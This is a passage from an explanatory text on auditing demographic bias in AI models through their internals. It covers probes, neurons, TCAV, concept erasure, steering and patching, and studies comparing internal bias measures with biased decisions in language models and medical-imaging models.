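The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The activation for a name in a medical note might be rebuilt as 3 times a "first name" feature plus 1.5 times a "hospital" feature, with every other feature at zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes newer versions as using separate matrices for the two steps and far more features than the activation has numbers.

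The features come without names, so Cunningham and colleagues showed GPT-4 passages in which a feature was active and asked it to describe the feature. A language model then used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

The labels' scores were often low. The first five features in one layer included "parts of individual names, especially last names", which scored 0.33, and "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11, meaning the label was worse than having no label. An auditor who searched the labels for "ethnicity" could miss the names feature even if it responded mainly to Hispanic surnames, so the auditor has to read the passages that activate a feature as well as its label.

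### Race and ethnicity cues in three language models

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) combines probes with a search for individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (American), Mistral-7B (French) and Qwen2.5-7B (Chinese). Its texts come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups, and C-REACT, a set of sentences from clinical notes. Some of the clinical sentences state the patient's race, while others only hint at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter.

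Linear probes on the final layer identified the correct group, out of four, for 75% to 78% of the ToxiGen statements. For patients, the probes chose among three groups and were correct for 90% to 94% of the sentences that stated race and 76% to 82% of those that hinted at it. The patient groups were very unequal in size, which can inflate accuracy. On macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each group equal weight, the probes did about as well on sentences that hinted at race (0.74 to 0.80) as on those that stated it (0.70 to 0.85).

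Hu and colleagues then looked for neurons that contribute to each probe's direction. A neuron here is one of the thousands of intermediate values in a layer. Each neuron *j* adds a fixed vector *v*ⱼ to the activation, multiplied by the neuron's own activity *a*ⱼ:

layer's contribution = Σ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ

They ranked the neurons in the last four layers by the cosine between each neuron's vector *v*ⱼ and the probe's direction. For the top 20, they listed the words that *v*ⱼ makes the model more likely to produce, and kept the neurons whose words clearly matched the group. This selection guarantees that some words match the group, but the other words are still informative. In all three models, neurons for Native Americans promoted words such as "colonial" and "colony". Several neurons for Black people promoted terms related to slavery, and one in Qwen promoted "racist", "Harlem" and "segregation".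 Others promoted offensive racial terms.

These words show an association but not necessarily a prejudice, because an accurate history book would also connect colonization with Native Americans. Other results reflect the dataset. When the probes were trained on hints, their direction for White patients pointed to Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language mentioned for White patients in the notes. In Qwen, the ToxiGen probe's direction for Black people corresponded mostly to code fragments and unrelated words, even though the probe was about as accurate overall as the other models' probes.

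Finally, the researchers asked the models to infer each patient's race from the hints alone. Llama labeled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Qwen made the same mistake 27 times, while Mistral's most common error was to label White patients as Black, which it did 16 times. The researchers then reversed the effect of the neurons for the wrongly predicted group, at five times their normal strength. This eliminated the main error in all three models when they used neurons found from explicit statements of race. The new answers were correct in every case for Qwen, about 80% of cases for Llama and 75% for Mistral.

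Neurons found from the hints had less effect, and some of the original errors remained. Stronger changes damaged the models, and at twenty times normal strength, 63% of Qwen's answers were unusable. Hu and colleagues conclude that a small set of neurons cannot fully explain or control the bias. The researchers asked the models directly for the patient's race, so the experiment shows that these neurons help a model name a race. They did not test whether the neurons affect diagnoses or treatment recommendations.

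### Present, but perhaps unused

Without an intervention like this one, a high association score, an accurate probe or a well-labeled feature shows only that the model contains information about a group. This is often unsurprising. For example, a model that may have to repeat an applicant's name has to represent that name, which usually reveals gender.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.2-3B recovered the gender of the name at the end of a message with a score of at most 0.72, where guessing gives about 0.50. Probes recovered a gender-associated feature of the wording with a score of 0.99. The paper suggests that the name therefore contributes less to the model's later computation, but probe scores alone cannot establish this, because a later layer could give a large weight to a weak signal.

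## How can an auditor tell whether the model uses what it has encoded?

An auditor can use either of two methods to test whether the model uses a concept it has encoded. Concept attribution measures how the output would change if the activations moved slightly along a concept direction. In an intervention, the auditor changes the activations while the model runs and records the effect on the output.

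### Testing with concept activation vectors

The best-known form of concept attribution is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They designed it for image classifiers. To find out whether a model associates aprons with women, an auditor would proceed as follows:

1. Collect photographs of women and a set of random images.
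2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector *v* is the probe's direction, at right angles to its boundary and pointing toward the photographs of women.
4. For each apron image *x*, compute the directional derivative *S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*. Here *a* is the image's activation, and *h* is the part of the model that turns this activation into a score for "apron". *S*(*x*) is the rate at which the apron score rises as the activation moves toward the concept.
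5. Divide the number of apron images with a positive *S*(*x*) by the total number of apron images. This share is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means the concept almost always raises the output, a score near 0 means it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent influence.

Even a random set of images produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They kept a result only if a t-test showed that the average score differed from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar check that compares the concept's scores with those of random vectors.

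Kim and colleagues applied the method to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers widely used at the time. Although neither model had gender or race among its labels, the "female" concept was highly relevant to the "apron" class. The concept of one racial group was similarly relevant to "ping-pong ball", and the signal grew stronger in layers closer to the output.

TCAV's developers also tested it on a case where they could check the answer. They trained classifiers on pictures with captions written into the image, some of them wrong. They then removed the captions to see whether accuracy fell, which would show that a classifier had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched what each classifier had relied on. But the researchers already knew which concepts to test, which is easier than finding a shortcut nobody suspects.

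### Why a negligible effect can score 1.0

Suppose an auditor computes derivatives for 100 apron images and 70 are positive. The TCAV score is 0.70, which suggests that the concept tends to raise the apron score. But if each positive derivative is 0.01 and each negative one is −1, the average is

(70 × 0.01 − 30 × 1) / 100 = −0.293

On average, then, moving toward the concept lowers the apron score.

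The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. In the toy hiring model, where score = *w* × *g* + *q*, the derivative along *g* equals *w* for every applicant. Weights of 0.3 and 0.0001 both give a TCAV score of 1.0, although with the smaller weight, changing *g* from −1 to +1 raises an applicant's score by only 0.0002. With a weight of exactly 0, no derivative is positive and the TCAV score is 0, the same as for a model that heavily penalizes the group. Repeating the procedure doesn't help, because a tiny effect that always has the same sign will pass the t-test.

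Weak concepts can also give unstable scores. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) notes that the vector depends on the random examples and on the training of the probe. With more examples the vector settles down, but a derivative close to zero can still change sign from one run to the next, and each change counts as a full vote. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no votes with graded ones:

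vote = Φ(α × *S*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With α = 1, a derivative of 0.01 counts as 0.504 and one of −1 as 0.159. The score in the apron example falls from 0.70 to 0.40, crossing the neutral value of 0.5. The result depends on α, and a very large α brings back the original score. An auditor who wants to know how much a concept matters should report the size of the derivatives as well as a TCAV score.

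A derivative describes only the response to a very small change. A slight shift along the gender direction might barely affect a model's output, even if a shift as large as the typical difference between men and women would change its decision. Testing the effect of the larger shift requires an intervention.

### Four ways to change an activation

Let *h* be an activation and *u* a concept direction of length 1, so that *h* · *u* measures how far the activation extends along the concept. Erasure sets this component to zero:

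*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*

Affine editing moves it to the midpoint between the two groups. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' average activations, then

*b* = ½(μ₁ · *u* + μ₂ · *u*)

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* − *b*)*u*

Steering, in its simplest form, adds a multiple of the direction:

*h*′ = *h* + λ*u*

In their audit of simulated credit and court decisions, Cyberey and colleagues removed the existing component before adding a new one, so that every case started from the same point. Activation swapping, usually called activation patching, copies the component from a run on a different input:

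*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u* + (*h*ₒₜₕₑᵣ · *u*)*u*

The same operation works on a whole layer or a single neuron.

In an invented case, the component along the gender direction averages 4 for men and 2 for women, and the later layers add 0.1 times this component to an applicant's score. One woman's component is 2.5.

| Intervention | Her component afterward | Change in her score |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | −0.25 |
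| Affine editing | 3 | +0.05 |
| Steering by the difference between the group averages | 4.5 | +0.20 |
| Swapping with a man whose component is 3.8 | 3.8 | +0.13 |

This model favors men, but erasing gender lowers the woman's score, because zero is below both groups' averages. Erasure closes the gap because it lowers the average man's score even more, by 0.40. An auditor who uses erasure therefore has to compare its effects on both groups.

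A component of zero may also be far from anything the model normally produces. In preliminary tests for *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that zeroing the race and gender directions left Google's Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so they used affine editing in their hiring experiments instead. For steering, *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that the difference between the two groups' average activations is the smallest shift that gives one group the same average as the other.

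### What erasure leaves behind

If erasing gender doesn't change a model's decisions, the model may not use gender, or the erasure may have been incomplete. *LEACE* (2023) shows that erasure leaves nothing for a linear probe to find if and only if the groups have the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so when these averages match, no linear probe trained in the usual way can improve on one that ignores the activation.

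The paper then derives the smallest edit that makes the averages equal:

*h*′ = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − μ)

The matrix *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the group, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. The vector μ is the average activation across both groups. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that simple erasure is the special case in which the activations already average zero and vary equally in every direction.

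*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out limits to this guarantee. For an attribute with two groups, the method removes at most one direction, and a linear score can still rank members of one group above the other when the averages are equal. Suppose one number in the activation is always 0 for men, while for women it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups average 0, so a standard probe finds nothing. But with equal numbers of men and women, the rule "above 0.5 means a woman" is right 87.5% of the time, and a later layer of the model could apply such a rule. If decisions stay the same after erasure, the auditor can conclude only that the model didn't depend on the part that was erased.

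### Tracing gender from a noun to a pronoun

Swapping can also show which parts of a model carry an attribute to the output. The technique, causal mediation analysis, comes from the study of cause and effect in fields such as medicine. Suppose a drug for a disease causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

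In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the components of a language model as possible mediators, meaning parts that carry some of the effect of a prompt on the model's output. They studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with prompts such as "The nurse said that". Their measure *y* was the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For this prompt the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, so *y* was 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and *y* rose to 13.1.

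total effect = *y*(man) / *y*(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6

To find a component's direct and indirect effects, they mixed the two runs:

direct effect = *y*(man, component as for "nurse") / *y*(nurse) − 1

indirect effect = *y*(nurse, component as for "man") / *y*(nurse) − 1

Suppose that giving one component its "man" value raises *y* for the nurse prompt from 0.14 to 0.42. The indirect effect is 2. Suppose also that *y* is 12.8 when the prompt says "man" but the component keeps its "nurse" value. The direct effect is then 90.4, so only a small part of the influence passes through this component.

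The researchers ran 2,873 such prompts, combining 17 templates with 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, changing about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of that 4% were in the word-embedding layer and the first layer after it. An auditor who tested neurons one at a time would have badly underestimated their influence, because the effects of changing each neuron separately added up to only 4.0, while changing all of them together had an effect of 112.3.

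In a second experiment, the researchers tested attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. They used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). They changed "she" to "he" and measured how the relative probability of the two endings shifted. Changing only 10 of the small model's 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which is not guaranteed in a model this complex.

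The total effect reflects ordinary grammar as well as stereotyping. Suppose a model gives "he" and "she" equal probability after "nurse", so that *y* is 1. If *y* still rises to 13.1 after "man", the total effect is 12.1, even though the model has no stereotype about nurses and correctly gives "he" a higher probability after "man". Some of the components that Vig and colleagues identified may therefore handle ordinary grammar. Training clearly matters, since the same model with random weights had a total effect of only 0.12. The output in these experiments is a pronoun or the end of a sentence, so they test how a model portrays people, not how it allocates jobs.

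### Race in simulated admissions and hiring

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) applied swapping to decisions. They tested two small chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, on invented applications to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. Each application listed a few qualifications and a name that suggested the applicant was Asian, Black, Latino or White, and the model answered yes or no.

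To measure bias, they gave each set of qualifications a name from each of the four groups, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0:

bias score = 100 × average standard deviation of the four decisions

The score is 0 if the name never matters and 50 if every application succeeds with names from two groups and fails with names from the other two. Gemma scored 13.54 in admissions and 8.55 in hiring. In admissions, adding an instruction not to discriminate raised its score to 19.60.

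They used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace, or set of directions, rather than deriving a race direction from example texts. The search takes two applications and replaces the part of the first one's activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from the second. It adjusts the subspace to make the model's decision match the one it would make if the second applicant's name appeared on the first application. In new tests on Gemma, the decisions matched up to 85% of the time in admissions and 84% in hiring. Llama's best result was 72%.

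The researchers then replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across all races. The first two rows of this table show the effect on Gemma when they used a subspace learned for the same task. The remaining rows show the effect when they learned the subspace from the original admissions prompts and applied it elsewhere.

| Decisions tested | Bias score before | Bias score after averaging | Change in overall acceptance rate |
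|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | +5.0 points |
| Hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | +2.3 points |
| Hiring, with the admissions subspace | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.3 points |
| Admissions, with the profile as a bulleted list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.2 points |
| Admissions, with race stated outright | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.5 points |

In admissions, averaging the race subspace raised the acceptance rate for Black applicants from 49.75% to 62.75% and lowered the rate for White applicants from 62% to 57.5%. Averaging the entire activation left the bias score at 11.94. These results are good evidence that Gemma used the information in the subspace to make these decisions.

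The bias score can be misleading on its own. When Nguyen and Tan removed the subspace entirely, Gemma's admissions score fell to 2.60. Its hiring score fell to 0, but only because the model now rejected everyone. Removing 500 random directions made Gemma reject everyone in both tasks.

The subspace carried over poorly to other prompts. When the profile was a bulleted list, averaging cut the bias score by two thirds, but Gemma then accepted fewer than 6% of applicants from any group. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, averaging the whole activation worked almost as well (5.05), so isolating the race subspace added little. The admissions subspace reduced bias in hiring, but removing random directions also cut the score, to 3.95. With Llama, averaging reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring, and it didn't carry over to any of the new settings.

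An auditor can't assume that a direction found with one prompt represents race in another. If editing the direction has no effect, the model may still be using race in a form the edit doesn't change. This may not always be a problem, since Karvonen and Marks found race and gender directions with synthetic prompts and used them successfully on real resumes.

### When the methods mislead

Most of these methods assume that the concept lies along one or a few directions. Nguyen and Tan got their best results with 500 directions for Gemma, whose activations have 2,048 numbers, and 1,000 for Llama, whose activations have 3,072. A subspace that spans about a quarter or a third of the activation's dimensions may contain much more than race.

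TCAV and steering also depend on examples that isolate the concept. If most of the striped objects in a set of examples are red, the vector for "striped" will partly represent red, a problem that Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. In a skin-cancer classifier, they found that entanglement made the TCAV results impossible to interpret. The choice of negative examples, which lack the concept, also substantially changed what a vector meant. In a related effect, when Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to the concept "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest.

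An auditor who finds the gender direction using texts about women and men in the same occupations would be less likely to capture occupation as well. Nicolson and colleagues recommend finding a concept's vector at several layers and checking how similar it is to the vectors for related concepts.

Finally, auditors who intervene on a model's activations assume that the altered activations resemble ones the model would produce itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily swapping values between activations breaks this assumption. Suppose that a model's normal activations are pairs of numbers within a distance of 1 from the center, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the normal range because it is about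 1.41 from the center. They found this kind of shift in all three of the common methods they tested, including one that patches along the difference between group averages.

Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. But it can activate parts of the network that normally play no role in the decision. The output might then change just as the auditor predicted, but for a reason unrelated to how the model normally works. As a control, auditors can make edits of the same size along random directions, which should have much less effect if the concept direction matters. They can also check whether the edit damages unrelated abilities. When Karvonen and Marks ran four edited models on a general-knowledge test, scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

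## Do internal measurements predict biased behavior?

Internal measurements sometimes predict biased behavior. Researchers who compared the two across many models found weak or inconsistent links in language models and fairly strong ones in models that read chest X-rays. The links tended to be stronger when both measurements used the same data and concerned the same bias.

If an internal measurement reliably predicted biased behavior, an auditor could score a language model once instead of testing every product built on it. To test this, researchers measure the internals and the behavior of each model in a set, then calculate the correlation *r* between the two measures. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 0 means that the two have little or no linear relationship. *r*² is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. A high correlation means that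 internal scores help to rank models by how biased their behavior is. It doesn't prove that any of the models uses what it encodes, because something else could affect both measures.

### Word vectors and the applications built on them

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, compared internal bias with application bias across hundreds of trained models. They trained word vectors, scored them with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), built an application on them and measured the application's bias. To make the vectors more or less biased, they either removed sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text or moved the finished vectors closer together or farther apart. They then repeated both measurements.

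One application worked out which person a pronoun refers to. Its test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", each paired with a version that swaps the pronoun's gender. The pronoun refers to the physician in both versions, so an application that does better with "he" is relying on a stereotype. The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, and its bias was the difference in its performance on tweets aimed at different groups.

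No correlation held across tasks, languages and types of word vector. The clearest link was in the pronoun task, where WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias for vectors from a program called word2vec, but no significant correlation for vectors from a second program, fastText. FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word, so a change to one word also affects others that share its fragments, which may have obscured the relationship. In English hate speech detection, the direction of the link depended on how the researchers had altered the vectors. The correlation for recall, the share of hateful tweets that the detector caught, was moderately positive when they moved the finished vectors and moderately negative when they edited the training text.

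The choice of program changed which group was worse off. Before any alteration, the fastText detector's precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec and the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for tweets aimed at men.

Part of the problem may be that the two measurements concerned different stereotypes. One of the standard WEAT word lists tests whether male words lie closer to math words and female words to arts words, while WinoBias tests whether an application associates doctors with men and secretaries with women. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the English experiments with 45 sets of vectors and took the WEAT words from the behavioral test. For WinoBias, these were the stereotypically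 male and female jobs in its sentences, plus "he", "him", "she" and "her".

| Behavioral test | Correlation with WEAT, words taken from the test | Correlation with WEAT, standard words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns (WinoBias) | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender gap | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, racial gap | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted bias in the pronoun task very well, but it still failed to predict bias in hate speech detection. This may be because a hateful word doesn't by itself make a tweet hateful, so the detector has to consider the whole tweet. The pronoun task depends on linking one word with another, which is similar to what WEAT measures.

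Katô and Miyao altered each set of vectors using an expanded version of the word list they then used to measure bias. The high correlations therefore show that strengthening or weakening the link between jobs and gender changes how an application treats jobs and gender. They are weaker evidence that WEAT could rank unaltered vectors. A good WEAT score also didn't guarantee good behavior. When WEAT was 0, the pronoun application still did about 10 points better on sentences that fit the stereotype.

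### Language models that read words in context

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to 19 language models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2, in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. To measure behavior, they tested how often the models mislabeled harmless text about each group as toxic. They also tested how toxic, negative or stereotyped the models' own writing about each group was. They summarized each measure by its variance across groups, so a model that treated all groups alike would score 0.

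Researchers in this field call measures of a language model "intrinsic" and measures of a finished application "extrinsic," but some intrinsic measures use only the model's outputs. Of the three intrinsic measures that Cao and colleagues used, only one, a version of WEAT for words in context, uses the model's activations. The other two compare the model's output probabilities for words or sentences. The study is therefore a weaker test of internal audits than its title suggests.

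The correlations for toxicity and negative sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and few were significantly positive. For stereotypes, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.10, and none was significant. Matching the measurements more closely raised some correlations. When the researchers replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in the original WEAT-style test with toxic and non-toxic words, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of the models' writing rose from 0.21 to 0.91. The correlation for race stayed at 0.41. When they removed prompts about religion that were already toxic or stereotyped, one correlation rose from −0.42 to 0.11.

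Delobelle and colleagues also compared association scores with bias in finished applications and found "no tangible evidence of intrinsic bias relating to extrinsic bias". But they had only five models. With so few, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so their experiments could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

The result can depend on the data used for the internal measurement. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied models that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. The models were trained on different versions of the data, including one with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation and one without words like "he" and "she". The internal measure, called compression, uses a probe to measure how much the activations shorten a description of everyone's gender. A higher value means gender is easier to extract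 from the activations.

Compression accounted for more than half the variation in one measure of biased predictions when the researchers ran the probe on the biographies (*r*² = 0.567), but almost none when they ran it on WinoBias sentences (*r*² = 0.025). The models and their behavior were the same in both comparisons. How easily a probe can extract gender from sentences about physicians and secretaries is apparently a poor predictor of how a model handles biographies.

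A behavioral measure can be just as unstable. In the same task, Orgad and Belinkov calculated how much more precise the model's predictions were for women than for men in each occupation. They then correlated this gap with the occupation's share of women in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test set, but −0.80 or −0.89 on versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation.

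The test set alone can create a gap in precision between genders. Suppose a model labels 80% of nurses and 2% of other people as nurses, regardless of gender. The test set has 90 female and 10 male nurses, plus 1,000 women and 1,000 men in other jobs. Among women, the model labels 72 nurses correctly and 20 other people wrongly, for a precision of 78%. Among men, it labels 8 nurses correctly and 20 other people wrongly, for a precision of 29%. If the test set had 50 nurses of each gender, precision would be 67% for both. An internal measure could hardly predict a gap that appears or disappears with the choice of test set.

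All of these studies used models that are now long outdated. They are better evidence about the measurements than about current chat models.

### How noisy measures hide a real link

Random error in either measurement lowers the correlation between them, even if the underlying link is strong. Suppose that each score is a true value plus an error:

measured score = true value + error

reliability = variance of the true values / variance of the measured scores

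A measure without error has a reliability of 1. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they don't change how the two measures vary together, but they add to the spread of each. A correlation divides the first quantity by the second, so it shrinks:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the internal measure × reliability of the behavioral measure)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the expected result is

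0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44

The internal measure would appear to account for 19% of the variation in behavior, when the true figure is 64%. That 19% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, but with 19 models a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant. A study of that size would therefore miss this strong link more than half the time.

Researchers can estimate a measurement's reliability by repeating it with different but equally suitable materials, and the results for language models are not encouraging. Delobelle and colleagues put the same words into different bland templates, such as "This is the ..." and "The ... is a person". BERT's bias scores from different templates often correlated weakly, and some correlated negatively. In a behavioral test, Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, a setting that controls how random its writing is, from 0.5 to 1.0.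 The share of its sentences that a classifier rated as negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

Noise pulls correlations toward zero, so it can't explain a consistently negative one. A correlation near zero could be due to noise, but two unrelated measures would also produce one. Even if the underlying correlation is stronger, an auditor who has only the noisy internal score can't benefit from it. In the example, that score's correlation with the model's true behavior would be 0.8 × √0.5, or about 0.57.

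### Surnames and status in current models

The August 2026 study of Chilean surnames tested much newer models. Abdullah X asked eight language models which social status they associated with a surname, then had them score applications that were identical except for the name. Each model answered 1,032 prompts, giving 8,256 responses in total. The 30 surnames included ten linked to Chile's elite, ten common ones, and ten rare ones without a status label, which served as a control for how common a name was. The 192 invented applicants were seeking university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid.

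| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames over common ones | Effect of an elite surname on the decision score, in standard deviations | Shown to be within ±0.10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.031 | Yes |
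| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −0.034 | No |

Every model except GPT-5.4 Nano gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and all eight gave them more than rare ones. The models' decisions hardly changed with the surname. For five models, an equivalence test showed that the surname's effect on decisions was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to show this. Llama 4 Maverick's decisions slightly favored elite surnames, although its association between those surnames and high status was among the weakest.

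Across the eight models, the strength of the association and the size of the decision effect had a correlation of 0.201. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative correlation to a strong positive one. The result also depends on the units, because 0.201 is calculated from effects in raw score points and some models spread their scores over a much wider range than others. Using the standardized effects in the table gives a correlation of about −0.19.

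Testing more models might not have settled the question either. If surnames barely affect any model's decisions, most of the variation in the decision effects is noise, which no measure of association could predict. The results for individual models are more informative. For example, an auditor who inferred from Gemini 3.6 Flash's association score that the model discriminates would have been wrong about this task.

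Because the associations came from prompts rather than activations, the study provides little evidence about internal audits. The results also depended heavily on how the prompts were worded. The main prompts required an answer about status, but when a second set allowed the models to reply that a surname was not enough information, four of the eight always did so. Gemini inferred a status for every elite surname and for none of the others. The researcher had planned to repeat some runs and try English prompts, but canceled these checks when spending passed a preset limit of $6.75. The reliability of both measures is therefore unknown.

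### Recognizing race in medical scans

The comparison is cleaner in medical imaging because researchers can train many similar models on the same scans and check the models' diagnoses against patients' records. Interest grew after *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models can learn to identify a patient's self-reported race from a scan, which radiologists had generally thought impossible.

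The reported accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient from the group than to a random patient outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The models also worked on data from other hospitals.

The researchers could not find out what the models were responding to. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The image models usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, and they did better than chance even with images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels.

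Other kinds of scan may reveal less about race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, but not race, and their race predictions did not carry over well between hospitals. The researchers concluded that the models were detecting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data.

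Models can also learn demographic information without being trained on demographic labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a general-purpose X-ray model trained this way. The researchers trained linear probes on its second-to-last layer and compared them with three radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging. On 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race, the probes recovered more demographic information than the radiologists did.

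### Unequal errors with several possible causes

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that diagnostic models consistently labeled sick patients as healthy more often when those patients belonged to under-served groups. Together with the previous finding, this could mean that the models recognize a patient's race and then use it in the diagnosis, but neither finding establishes this.

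In a common test, researchers freeze a diagnostic model, replace its last layer with a new one, called a probe, and train the probe to predict race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* why a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses race in its diagnoses. The probe can succeed by combining the model's features in a way that the original last layer never did.

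Suppose a model describes each object with two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. An object is blue if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is positive and round if *x*₁ − *x*₂ is positive. The model needs both numbers to sort objects by color, and a probe could use them to identify shape perfectly. But if *x*₁ goes up by 1 and *x*₂ goes down by 1, the object's shape may change while the sum, and therefore the predicted color, stays the same. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute.

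They then looked for other causes of the unequal errors in two public collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, which together contain more than 300,000 chest X-rays. Black patients in these collections were younger on average than White patients and had different rates of some conditions. To account for these differences, the researchers drew new test sets in which the racial groups were the same size and had similar ages and rates of disease.

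| Collection and task | What the rate measures | Original test set, Black / White | Adjusted test set, Black / White |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, "no finding" | Patients wrongly given a clean result | 23% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
| MIMIC-CXR, "no finding" | Patients wrongly given a clean result | 25% / 19% | 21% / 20% |
| CheXpert, fluid around the lungs | Cases detected | 71% / 77% | 72% / 78% |
| MIMIC-CXR, fluid around the lungs | Cases detected | 79% / 84% | 80% / 85% |

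The gaps in wrongly clean results almost vanished, so most of that disparity seems to have come from differences between the groups of patients rather than from the model's treatment of race. The gaps also stayed about the same when the researchers used a model trained on one collection to read scans from the other, which supports this explanation.

Adjusting the test set did not shrink the gaps in detecting fluid, and the adjustment can't explain why. The models missed more cases of fluid among Black patients but also raised fewer false alarms, as if their threshold for reporting it were higher for these patients. The adjustment also doesn't change the ages and illnesses of the patients a hospital treats, and in the original MIMIC-CXR data, Black patients were still more likely to receive a wrongly clean result.

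### Encoding and diagnostic errors in 3,456 models

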